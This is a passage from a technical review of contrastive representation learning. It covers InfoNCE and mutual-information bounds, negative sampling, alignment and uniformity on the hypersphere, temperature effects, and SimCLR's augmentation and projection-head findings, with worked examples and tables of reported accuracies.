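InfoNCE already has this form. Write $s(x,c)$ for the logarithm of the critic's score, and divide the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the score of the true partner $x_d$. The value becomes

$$V_K=\log K-\mathbb E\Big[\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq d}e^{\,s(x_j,c)-s(x_d,c)}\Big)\Big].$$

Only the differences between the negatives' scores and the true partner's score remain. If the same encoder $g$ processes both views and the score is the inner product $g(x)^\top g(c)$, the expectation is exactly the multi-class K-pair loss, which Kihyuk Sohn proposed for metric learning in 2016.

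This reading fits the critic experiment better. Measuring information calls for the most flexible critic available, so an inner product is a poor choice. A simple critic is better for learning useful distances, because whoever uses the representation later will also compare vectors in a simple way. Metric learning also has a long tradition of choosing negatives carefully, since a network learns little from negatives that are already far from the anchor.

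The metric-learning view explains why the contrastive loss produces a simple geometry, but not why that geometry should match any useful classes. In supervised metric learning, the labels determine which items should be close, whereas in contrastive learning the augmentations do.

### Negatives that break the bound

The proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information requires negatives drawn independently from the overall distribution, but practitioners often choose them differently. Contrastive predictive coding on images uses other patches of the same photograph as some of its negatives. For speech, van den Oord and colleagues found that their probe identified 65.5% of phones when the negatives came from the same speaker, compared with 64.6% when they came from mixed speakers.

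Tschannen and colleagues prove that with dependent samples, the InfoNCE value is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. For example, it can be too high for the halved photographs, where the halves share only the subject (2 bits). Suppose there are eight candidates, and the seven negatives are chosen so that none shows the same subject as the true partner. The best critic then always finds the partner, so the loss is zero and the value is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, one more than the halves share. Removing false negatives like this may well improve the representation, but it invalidates the bound.

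They also tested the effect on Gaussian data, where the true mutual information can be calculated. Each pair $(X,Y)$ was the sum of a random part, drawn once per batch and shared by all its pairs, and noise drawn separately for each pair. InfoNCE and NWJ both gave values above the true mutual information. When the pairs were drawn independently, both stayed below it.

For example, suppose the two coordinates have a correlation of −0.5 in the shared part and 0.9 in the noise, and both parts have the same variance. Over the whole dataset, the two effects nearly cancel, so the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is only 0.2, or 0.03 bits of mutual information. Within a batch, however, the shared part is constant and the candidates differ only in their noise, so the model is tested on a relationship worth 1.2 bits.

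*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (Wu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) proves that InfoNCE remains a lower bound on mutual information if the negatives come from a restricted region in which every candidate scores higher with the anchor than the average candidate does. InfoNCE subtracts the logarithm of the negatives' summed scores. Because the logarithm is concave, ordinary negatives make this term, on average, at most as large as it would be if each of them had exactly the average score. Negatives from the restricted region all score above the average, so they make the term larger still. The InfoNCE value is therefore no higher than it is with ordinary negatives, and it stays below the mutual information.

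The bound can become very loose. In the example with halved photographs, the best critic gives a score of 4 to a candidate with the right subject and 0 to any other, and the average score is 1. Negatives with above-average scores then all show the right subject, so the model can only guess and the value is 0 bits, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound on 2 bits. The theorem also doesn't cover negatives that are easier than average, as in the example with eight candidates. It covers patches of the same photograph only if they all score above the average, which isn't guaranteed.

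Harder negatives nevertheless improved the representations. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues reached 81.2% accuracy with ordinary negatives and 81.4% with negatives drawn only from the region of high scores. Accuracy rose to 84.7% when they also excluded the closest candidates, which are the most likely to be false negatives. On ImageNet, with a small network, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 45.3% with the restricted region, and to 47.3% when they tightened the region gradually during training. They acknowledge that their bound is looser than InfoNCE, so the looser bound went with better features, as in the experiment with different critics. They leave the relationship between tight bounds and good representations to future work.

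### A corrected loss that doesn't help

These comparisons leave open the possibility that more accurate estimates would lead to better representations if the estimator were accurate for the right reasons and everything else stayed the same. Ryu and colleagues tested this by training with their anchored InfoNCE, which had given the most accurate estimates on the benchmark.

Every run trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images from 100 classes, with the same batch size, optimiser and other settings. Only the loss differed between runs.

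| Loss | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| InfoNCE | 65.98 |
| InfoNCE with anchor | 65.74 |
| Chi-squared | 65.59 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 61.69 |
| Spherical | 4.33 |

The anchor greatly improved the estimates, but this clearly didn't carry over to the features. A gap of 0.24 points on one dataset is too small to conclude that the anchor does any harm. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the factor ordinary InfoNCE leaves undetermined in each context is in practice either nearly constant or irrelevant to the representation.

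The anchor does help where the absolute value of the ratio matters. In one test, two proteins were predicted to interact if their estimated pointwise mutual information exceeded a threshold. For enzymes called kinases and their targets, the anchored loss scored 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the next best estimator scored 0.77. Ordinary InfoNCE cannot be used this way because its unknown factor makes scores from different contexts incomparable.

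### The factorised density ratio

Ryu and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning should be understood as factorising the density ratio, or its logarithm. Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible first view, a column for every possible second view, and the density ratio of the pair in each cell. Training assigns a short vector to each row and each column, so that the inner product of two vectors approximates the cell where they meet:

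$$g_1(x)^\top g_2(y)\;\approx\;\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Some of the losses approximate the ratio itself and not its logarithm.

In the halved photographs example, each half can be represented by a vector with four coordinates, one for each subject, with a 2 in the coordinate of its own subject and zeros elsewhere. The inner product of two such vectors is 4 if the subjects agree and 0 if they don't, which equals the density ratio. A husky under a clear sky and a husky under an overcast sky have identical rows in the table, so they get the same vector. A linear probe can read the subject directly from that vector.

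Mutual information doesn't favour this solution over others, since keeping the sky or encrypting the output leaves the 2 bits unchanged. But inner products of encrypted vectors would not reproduce the table. The factorisation determines the geometry as well as the content, at least if the vectors have no spare coordinates to store the sky in.

Researchers had already shown that skip-gram, a method for learning word vectors, approximately factorises the pointwise mutual information between words. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, and proposes using the density ratios these models estimate for tasks like measuring how much two datasets differ.

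The table of results also shows that the factorisation is not a complete explanation, because how training reaches the density ratio matters too. With an ideal network and unlimited data, the anchored, Jensen–Shannon and spherical losses all have the correct density ratio as their optimum, yet their measured accuracies range from 4% to 66%. The Jensen–Shannon loss corresponds to a game with a single candidate, and Ryu and colleagues take its lower score as evidence that many candidates help. They attribute the collapse of the spherical loss to optimisation difficulties.

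The factorisation also can't produce classes that the table doesn't contain. Suppose the two views are exact copies of a photograph, with no augmentation. In the folder of 10,000 photographs, the ratio is then 10,000 for a photograph paired with itself and 0 for any other pair, so two huskies are no more closely related than a husky and a tanker. Wu and colleagues prove that, without augmentations, the loss stays the same however the vectors are shuffled among the photographs. Their networks still learned something without augmentations, though much less than with them, and the researchers suggest that the architecture and training method favour some of these arrangements over others.

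### New objectives that start from mutual information

Researchers have continued to derive new methods from mutual information in 2026, and some of these methods work well. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* starts from a lemma that minimising the InfoNCE loss is equivalent to maximising mutual information, but the proof only establishes the InfoNCE inequality. Reducing the loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, while the mutual information itself can stay constant, as it did for the invertible encoders of Tschannen and colleagues.

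The method adds a small trainable module that alters one of the two views. The module is designed to increase the entropy of the image, on the reasoning that more varied inputs lead to more varied representations. But the entropy of continuous variables depends on scale. Doubling every pixel value of a 224 × 224 colour image raises this entropy by 150,528 bits, one for each of its numbers, but adds no information, because halving the values recovers the original image. Linsker met the same problem in 1988 with weights that could grow without limit. This method limits the expansion with a penalty on the difference between the two branches and a constraint on the encoder.

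With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a standard contrastive baseline reached 52.5% in a linear probe, and the full method reached 59.4%. The module alone accounted for 6.3 points of this 6.9-point gain. On a 100-class subset, it also improved BYOL by 0.8 points and SimSiam by 0.7. Neither method uses negatives or InfoNCE, so the InfoNCE bound on mutual information cannot explain their improvement. The paper notes that the module can be seen as a learned augmentation, and a better augmentation would explain the results equally well.

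*A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* provides a closer test because it reports estimates of information alongside accuracy. It adds a second game to the usual one of matching items. In the second game, the model gets the values of one output channel across a batch and has to find the same channel in the other view among 8,192 candidates. The ceiling on the information estimate from this game depends on the number of channels, not the batch size.

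The second game also bounds mutual information, but only after subtracting a penalty for dependence between channels. This penalty cannot be computed during training, so the loss omits it, and the maximised value is no longer guaranteed to be a bound. The results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Training objective | Linear probe (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) | Item-matching score (nats) | Estimated information per channel (nats) |
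| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items only | 64.2 | 72.7 | 5.21 | 131.7 |
| Channels only | 65.8 | 72.6 | 4.52 | 207.6 |
| Both | 67.2 | 73.2 | 5.22 | 224.0 |

The estimated information between matching channels rises with the probe's accuracy, as an advocate of the information view would expect. The item-matching score (the ordinary InfoNCE value) does not, since the model trained only on channels has the lowest score but a more accurate probe than the model trained only on items. Three models are too few to decide which measure is right, and training on channels also changed other things, such as the correlation between channels, which fell by about 23%.

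Fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on labels, removes most of the advantage. SimCLR, the standard contrastive method for images, reached only 63.2% in the linear probe but 73.9% after fine-tuning, more than any of the three models in the table. This is expected if the new objective mainly made information easier for a linear classifier to use, since fine-tuning can rearrange the representation, while a linear probe leaves it fixed.

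Another recent objective, *SMI* (2026), replaces estimation with a formula. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. The method applies a transformation inspired by this formula to the correlations between outputs, then trains matching outputs to agree and different outputs not to duplicate one another. Because it uses pairwise correlations, it rewards only dependence that a linear classifier can use, which avoids the problem of the compressed file by design. It still depends on the choice of views. According to the paper, strong augmentations can occasionally produce positive pairs that share little meaning, even though both views come from the same image.

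## Alignment and uniformity: the loss as geometry on a sphere

If the density ratio determines how similar two vectors should be, it also determines part of the geometry of the representation. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) describes this geometry for the most common form of InfoNCE. In this form, every output vector has length one, and so lies on a sphere, and the critic scores two vectors $u$ and $v$ as $e^{u\cdot v/\tau}$, where $\tau > 0$ is the *temperature*. With very many negatives, the loss splits into two terms. The *alignment* term is lowest when the two views of each positive pair land on the same point, and the *uniformity* term is lowest when all the views together spread evenly over the sphere.

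### The limit with many negatives

Let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors of a positive pair and $w_1,\dots,w_M$ those of the negatives. Writing the logarithm of the InfoNCE fraction as a difference gives

$$\mathcal L_M=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E[u\cdot v]+\mathbb E\Big[\log\Big(e^{u\cdot v/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^M e^{u\cdot w_i/\tau}\Big)\Big].$$

Subtracting $\log M$ divides everything inside the logarithm by $M$. The true partner's score then shrinks to zero as $M$ grows, while the sum over the negatives becomes an average and approaches its expected value. Therefore

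$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\big(\mathcal L_M-\log M\big)=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E[u\cdot v]+\mathbb E_u\Big[\log\mathbb E_w\,e^{u\cdot w/\tau}\Big].$$

The error at finite $M$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt M$. The negative of the limit is the InfoNCE bound on mutual information with unlimited candidates.

The first term measures alignment, because $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\,u\cdot v$ for vectors of length one. The second term is large when many other points lie close to a typical point. Wang and Isola prove that only the uniform distribution minimises it. At a minimum, the inner average must be the same at every occupied point, so the logarithm can move outside both averages. Up to a constant, the term is then the logarithm of the average of $e^{-\lVert u-w\rVert^2/(2\tau)}$ over all pairs of points. Any distribution can be written as the uniform one plus a deviation. The cross term in this average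 is zero because, by symmetry, every point on the sphere has the same average closeness to a uniform distribution. The term from the deviation alone is positive for this kernel, so any deviation raises the average.

*Shared Gaussianization* (2026) shows that the large-batch loss exceeds its lowest conceivable value by exactly the sum of an alignment gap and a uniformity gap. No encoder can close both gaps on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment puts all views of a photograph on one point, so 10,000 photographs occupy at most 10,000 points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly.

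### Four photographs on a circle

Suppose the whole dataset is one spaniel, one husky, one tanker and one sailing boat, the sphere is a circle, and the temperature is 0.5. If the encoder maps all views of a photograph to one point, the alignment term is $-1/0.5=-2$. If the four points are the corners of a square, each has similarity 1 to itself, 0 to two others and −1 to the opposite corner. The uniformity term is then

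$$\log\frac{e^{2}+1+1+e^{-2}}{4}=0.87,$$

and the loss is −1.13. Other arrangements give these values:

| Arrangement | Alignment term | Uniformity term | Loss (nats) | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four photographs on one point | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Four separate points within one degree of arc | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Two photographs at each end of a diameter | −2.00 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 1 |
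| Corners of a square | −2.00 | 0.87 | −1.13 | 2 |
| Every view at a random place on the circle | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

The square has the lowest loss of the five. The two views share as much information when the four points are crowded together as when they form the square, since either view still identifies the photograph. But the loss for the crowded points is no lower than that of a complete collapse. As in the shuffling argument of Wu and colleagues, the photographs can swap corners without changing the loss, so representations that are well aligned and evenly spread can still mix classes.

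### What distance adds to information

Linsker's split of mutual information also has two terms, which for two views become

$$I(U;V)=H(U)-H(U\mid V).$$

Uniformity corresponds to the first term, the entropy of the representation. Wang and Isola make this precise with a standard method for estimating entropy from samples, which places a small bump of probability on every point, sums the bumps into a density, and averages the logarithm of that density over the points. The uniformity term is this average plus a constant, so reducing it raises the estimated entropy.

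Alignment corresponds to the second term, the conditional entropy, but is stricter. The conditional entropy is low whenever one view's vector determines the other's, wherever the two lie. Suppose the two views have separate encoders, and the second rotates the square by a quarter turn. Each vector still determines its partner, so the information remains 2 bits. But the vectors in each positive pair are now at right angles, and the loss rises from −1.13 to 0.87.

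The loss can therefore distinguish representations that mutual information cannot. Stretching one region of the sphere and compressing another changes $H(U)$ and $H(U\mid V)$ by the same amount, so their difference, the mutual information, stays the same. The loss replaces the conditional entropy with a distance, so the changes no longer cancel. Distance also matters to a linear probe. Wang and Isola point out that a class that forms a compact cap on a sphere is linearly separable from everything else, because a hyperplane can cut off the cap. In flat space, other classes can surround a compact cluster so that no single hyperplane separates it from them.

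### The role of temperature

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives most similar to the anchor. Wang and Liu (2020) show in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the loss pushes each negative away with a force proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its similarity to the anchor. If the anchor is an image of a husky and the negatives are another husky, a spaniel and a tanker, with similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, then at a temperature of 1 the negatives receive 47%, 32% and 21% of the total push. At 0.1, the other husky receives 98%, even though it is a false negative.

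As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a model that Wang and Liu trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. At very high temperatures, all negatives count equally, and the loss depends only on the average similarity between points. That average is zero for the square, but it is also zero when two photographs sit at each end of a diameter, so the loss no longer favours an even spread.

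In between, Wang and Liu measured a trade-off. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet:

| Temperature | Linear probe (%) | Uniformity (higher is more even) | Mean similarity within a class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 71.53 | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 75.10 | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 69.03 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.57 | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| All negatives weighted equally | 48.09 | 1.74 | 0.53 |

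The most evenly spread representation did not perform best. A low temperature spreads the points out partly by pushing members of the same class apart. When Wang and Liu kept equal weights on the negatives but used only the 4,095 nearest, accuracy rose from 48.09% to 74.31%, so much of the loss's success comes from concentrating on similar items.

Temperature also affects how tight the information bound is. For the square, the bound is 1.63 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.00 bits, the true value, at 0.1. Lowering the temperature can tighten the bound while making the features worse, as the more flexible critics did for Tschannen and colleagues.

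### Do the two measures predict accuracy?

Wang and Isola trained hundreds of encoders, including 306 for STL-10, a set of small photographs, and 64 for predicting depth in indoor scenes. They measured the average distance between positive pairs and how evenly the representations were distributed overall. The encoders that did well on both measures were consistently the most accurate.

They also tested whether better alignment and uniformity cause higher accuracy. They took an encoder they had trained at a poor temperature, 2.5, and continued training it on one measure or both. Improving only one made the other measure and the accuracy worse, while improving both steadily raised accuracy.

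Finally, they replaced the contrastive loss with a weighted sum of the two measures. They compared the best settings of each kind.

| Data and task | Contrastive loss (%) | Alignment plus uniformity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STL-10, object class | 80.46 | 81.15 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.80 | 74.60 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 67.5 | 67.69 |
| Sentences, sentiment of film reviews | 77.51 | 73.76 |
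| Sentences, sentiment of product reviews | 83.86 | 80.95 |

For images, the two measures capture everything useful in the loss, and perhaps slightly more. For text, replacing the loss with them lowered the score by about three to four points. The text model differed from the theory in using separate encoders for the two sentences of a pair and in not normalising the vectors during contrastive training. The image results also depend on augmentations that mostly preserve the classes, because alignment treats any two views of an item as equivalent, whatever they show.

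### Recovering the hidden variables

Why should an even, aligned arrangement reflect anything meaningful about the world? Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, answer that the encoder recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, such as an object's position and the direction of the light. They assume that

- the hidden variables form a point $z$ on a sphere, and all points are equally likely;
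- an unknown process turns each $z$ into an observation, and different points never give the same observation;
- the partner $\tilde z$ in a positive pair has a probability proportional to $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$, so it usually lies near $z$, equally near in every direction.

The proof has three steps. With unlimited negatives, the loss equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of the partner and the distribution implied by the model's scores. A sufficiently flexible encoder minimises this cross-entropy by making the two distributions equal, so inner products between representations match those between hidden variables, up to scale. Finally, a map of a sphere that preserves inner products must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so the encoder recovers $z$ up to this transformation, which a linear probe can undo.

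Any invertible function of $z$, including the encryption described earlier, preserves the mutual information. The critic's inner product and the assumption about positive pairs together exclude all of these functions except rotations.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten hidden variables and a random neural network that generated the observations. A linear regression on the learned representations explained 99.4% of the variance in the hidden variables, compared with 67.0% from the raw observations and 99.7% from a network trained on the true values. In the settings that broke the assumptions, the explained variance stayed between 98.1% and 99.9%. It dropped sharply once the hidden variables were more tightly clustered than the positive pairs, because a positive partner was then no easier to recognise than a random item.

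Researchers cannot run this test on natural photographs, because nobody knows the true hidden variables. The assumption that a partner is equally near in every direction is also doubtful. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoNCE* that theories of this kind overlook how people use contrastive learning, for example by assuming equal variance across all hidden variables. Cropping a photograph of a husky never changes the breed, but it often changes the husky's position in the frame. If an augmentation redraws a property completely at random, the two views share no information about it, and no contrastive loss can recover it.

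### Information as a by-product

*A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) also starts from how the data are generated, but it separates what an item's views share from what differs between them. In the model, each item has some content $y$, such as "this husky". Each view $x^j$ is generated from its own vector $z^j$, which is drawn from a cluster belonging to $y$. The position of $z^j$ within the cluster encodes the view's style, such as orientation or colour.

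Fitting this model to data involves two opposing forces. One term pulls the vectors of an item's views towards the centre of their cluster. Another requires that each view can be reconstructed from its vector, which keeps the vectors distinct. Contrastive methods have no reconstruction term. Bizeul and colleagues show that InfoNCE approximates the first term and replaces the second with the entropy of all the vectors, giving

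$$\log p(z,z^+\mid y)-\log p(z)-\log p(z^+)$$

for a positive pair. Averaged over pairs, this has the form of mutual information. In this account, then, mutual information appears because entropy stands in for reconstruction, and it isn't the reason that the method works. Entropy keeps different items apart, but nothing keeps the views of one item apart, so each cluster collapses to a point and the style is lost.

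They also argue that the choice of critic, the function that scores pairs of views, is evidence against the information account. Pointwise mutual information has no lower limit, since some pairs of views never occur together, while cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1. If contrastive learning worked by estimating information, an unbounded score should work better than a bounded one, but it works worse.

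Bizeul and colleagues then trained the full model, reconstruction included, and called it SimVAE. They compared it with SimCLR using a small nonlinear classifier.

| Dataset | SimCLR (%) | SimVAE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, digit | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| FashionMNIST, type of clothing | 74.9 | 82.1 |
| CelebA, gender of a face | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, object | 67.4 | 51.8 |

SimVAE also predicted hair colour in CelebA more accurately than the contrastive models. The theory predicts this because the augmentations shift colours. Reconstructions from the contrastive representations had often lost the original colour and orientation. On CIFAR-10, however, SimVAE was almost 16 points behind, so the model accounts better for what contrastive learning discards than for its success on natural images. Bizeul and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of generating realistic images.

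Encoding style that the views don't share neither raises nor lowers the mutual information, as with the sky in the halved photographs. Maximising information therefore doesn't by itself discard that detail. The alignment term discards it, because any difference between the two vectors of a positive pair raises the loss.

### Gaussian representations

When points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any single coordinate nearly follows a Gaussian distribution. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to explain why contrastive representations often look Gaussian. It assumes that alignment stops improving at some point in training, after which only better uniformity can lower the loss. If the vectors also have nearly equal lengths before normalisation, the unnormalised vectors look Gaussian too. The argument describes the best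 possible solution but does not prove that training reaches it.

Betser and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 once with InfoNCE and once with labels. After contrastive training, 96.1% of the coordinates passed a test for normality, compared with 6.2% after supervised training. Almost all coordinates of CLIP and DINO also passed. DINO learns without labels or negative pairs, so the Gaussian shape is not specific to InfoNCE.

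If the vectors average to zero, the mean similarity of positive pairs is at most $\eta^2$. For each property of a view, the original image determines some share of the variance, and $\eta^2$ is the largest such share. A property that the augmentations never change has a share of 1. If the augmentations always preserve the class, the limit is therefore 1, which the similarity of unit vectors can never exceed anyway. The limit constrains alignment only when the augmentations can change every property, including the class.

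For Gaussian outputs the entropy reading becomes almost exact. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) proves that the large-batch loss then equals, up to a constant,

$$t\,\mathbb E\lVert u-v\rVert^2-\tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma+\epsilon I)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the outputs, $t$ sets the weight of alignment and $\epsilon=1/(2t)$. The middle term is, up to a constant, minus the entropy of a Gaussian with a little added noise. The first term is still a distance and not a conditional entropy.

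Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, impose the Gaussian shape directly. They prove that an isotropic Gaussian, one with equal spread in every direction, uniquely minimises the worst-case risk over downstream tasks. As *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) describes the method, one term brings the representations of different views together, and another projects them onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard Gaussian. The method needs neither negative pairs nor an estimate of information, yet it matched the best existing methods in tests covering more than 60 architectures. This supports the geometric account, in which alignment must be combined with something that prevents collapse, and InfoNCE's negatives are only one way to do that. A weaker form of the information account still holds, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance.

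Researchers disagree about whether equal spread is the right target, and *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) rejects it in its title. A guarantee for the worst case also treats every task alike, while people who sort photographs care about some properties far more than others. The overall shape doesn't determine where individual photographs go. Betser and colleagues note that classes can form well-separated clusters even when the overall distribution is nearly Gaussian. The same overall shape is possible with photographs of huskies scattered among those of tankers.

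## SimCLR and the choice of positive and negative pairs

The choice of pairs determines which views training pulls together and which it pushes apart, and so whether a husky ends up next to other huskies or next to tankers. Le-Khac and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning may shift the field's effort from engineering architectures to engineering data. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which shows this most clearly because it uses ordinary networks and puts most of its design into the pairs.

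### One batch in SimCLR

SimCLR makes two augmented views of each photograph, so a batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views. Each view is used in turn as the anchor, with the other view of the same photograph as its positive and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views as negatives. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, turns each view into a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers, and a projection head with one hidden layer maps $h$ to a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. The loss is InfoNCE with a temperature, computed on the $z$ vectors after scaling them to length one, with $2N-1$ candidates for each anchor.

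SimCLR augments images with random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Each crop keeps between 8% and 100% of the image's area, and SimCLR enlarges it to full size and flips it half the time.

Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales activations by their mean and variance over a batch. When training is spread over many processors, both views of a photograph sit on the same processor, so the local mean and variance carry information about which views belong together. The model can then get better at matching views without learning better features. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the mean and variance over all processors.

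On ImageNet, a linear probe on SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the same network trained on labels. A SimCLR network four times as wide reached 76.5%. SimCLR's advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, about 13 per class, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 75.5% top-5 accuracy, compared with 48.4% for a network trained on those labels alone.

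### Why cropping needs colour distortion

To compare augmentations, Chen and colleagues always cropped both views, then altered only one of them with one or two further transformations, such as colour distortion, blurring, rotation or added noise. No single transformation was enough for good representations, even though the model could almost always find the true partner. Combining two made the matching task harder and the representations much better, and the combination of cropping and colour distortion stood out.

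*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* attributes the benefit of colour distortion to the fact that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. The paper plots histograms of pixel intensities and finds that these alone suffice to tell images apart. If the colours are not distorted, a network can match a crop of a husky's ear to a crop of its tail because both have the same mix of grey and white, without learning anything about dogs.

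The effect of stronger distortion supports this explanation:

| Colour distortion | SimCLR, linear probe (%) | Trained on labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One eighth strength | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Half strength | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Full strength | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Full strength with blurring | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

AutoAugment, a set of augmentations found by searching for what helps supervised training, worked best for the network trained on labels but not for SimCLR. Strong colour distortion helps SimCLR by preventing the network from matching two crops of an image by their colours alone. It probably doesn't help by imitating realistic changes of lighting, because it slightly hurt supervised training.

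Distorting the colours improved the features, which is awkward for the information account because, by the data-processing inequality, distorting one view cannot increase the information it shares with the other. Accuracy at matching positive pairs is also a poor guide to feature quality. When Chen and colleagues trained without scaling the vectors to length one, the model picked the right match 92.1% of the time and its probe reached 57.0% accuracy. With scaling and a temperature of 0.1, matching accuracy was lower, at 87.8%, but probe accuracy was higher, at 64.4%.

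### What the projection head throws away

The loss is computed on $z$, but downstream tasks use $h$. Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe was over ten points more accurate on $h$ than on $z$, and that training without a projection head also lowered accuracy by over ten points. They suspected that $z$ loses information because training makes it insensitive to the augmentations, and tested this by training small networks to predict, from either layer, which transformation an image had undergone.

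| What to predict | Guessing (%) | From $h$ (%) | From $z$ (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Both layers had 2,048 dimensions in this test, so the difference isn't due to their size. The projection head had discarded the information about rotation, while $h$ still contained much of it.

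An encoder that perfectly met the training objective would discard whatever the augmentations change, even when a downstream task depends on it. It would be useless for separating golden spaniels from black ones, which requires colour, or for finding capsized boats, which requires orientation. The projection head absorbs much of this loss of information, leaving the layer before it, $h$, more versatile. The quality of $h$ therefore depends on how far it falls short of meeting the objective, which no theory of the loss alone can predict.

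### Other sources of positive pairs

Researchers also take positive pairs from the structure of their data. The loss can reward only what the two views share, and what they share depends on the source of the pairs.

| Source | What the views share | What training tends to ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two augmented crops | Parts of one scene | Colour, scale, position |
| Neighbouring patches | The object or surface they both touch | Exact local detail |
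| Colour channels | Shapes and layout | Whatever only one channel shows |
| Video frames | An object that persists over time | Pose, lighting, viewpoint |
| Nearest neighbours | Whatever the current encoder finds similar | Differences between similar items |
| Image and caption | What people mention in words | What captions leave out |

Chen and colleagues point out that random cropping includes two older designs. One crop may lie inside the other, so that the model matches a part to the whole, or the two may lie side by side, like the neighbouring patches in contrastive predictive coding. Nearest neighbours are the only source of positive pairs in the table that depends on the encoder. They can pair photographs of two different huskies, which augmenting a single photograph never does, but they can also reinforce the encoder's mistakes.

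Positive pairs can share features that the representation should ignore. In speaker recognition, the usual positive pair is two segments of the same recording, which share a microphone and room as well as a speaker. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) reviews several remedies. One method searches the representations for recordings that probably come from the same speaker under different conditions and uses them as positives. Another matches voices to faces in videos to find separate recordings of one person.

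Image-text models such as CLIP use a photograph and its caption as a positive pair and the captions of the other photographs in the batch as negatives. Recent retrieval models do the same with queries and targets. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes one that searches across text and images, and shows that how well this method works depends heavily on how batches are made. Its training collection includes HatefulMemes, with 2 categories, VOC2007, with 20, and N24News, with 24. If a batch comes from a balanced dataset with two categories, half of its negatives are false because they share the query's category. The remedy was to pool these datasets with a fourth, SUN397, and draw batches from the pool, which changed the negatives but not the positive pairs.

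### Choosing positive pairs by measured information

Chen and Yang instead use mutual information to choose the pairs. They give the example of two birds flying together and a toy bird on the ground. All three look alike, but one bird's position is informative about another's only for the two real birds.

InfoAug cuts the first frame of a video into 40 patches. A tracking program follows the centre of each patch through the video, and a second program estimates its depth, which gives each patch a path in three dimensions. InfoAug then estimates the mutual information between every two paths from the distances between neighbouring data points, and pairs each patch with the one whose path has the highest mutual information with its own. It leaves out patches that barely move, since a few seconds of video cannot show whether two stationary things are related. Training uses only the first frame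 and combines these pairs with ordinary augmented pairs, with a separate projection head for each kind.

Chen and Yang added InfoAug to seven training methods and tested each on three datasets of small images. Accuracy rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.3 points on average. Part of this gain came from using a second patch of the same scene. When they chose that patch at random, accuracy rose in 12 of the 21 comparisons, and the average gain was 0.6 points. Choosing it by information gave higher accuracy than choosing it at random in 17 of the 21.

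Selecting pairs by measured information therefore helped, but by less than a point over the control. They trained on only 90 videos, and the advantage disappeared on larger collections, which they attributed to short clips and shaky cameras. The measure also covers only information about movement, so a husky and the sledge it pulls would score highly as a pair, even though they would be a poor pair for learning to tell dogs from vehicles.

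### Counting the false negatives

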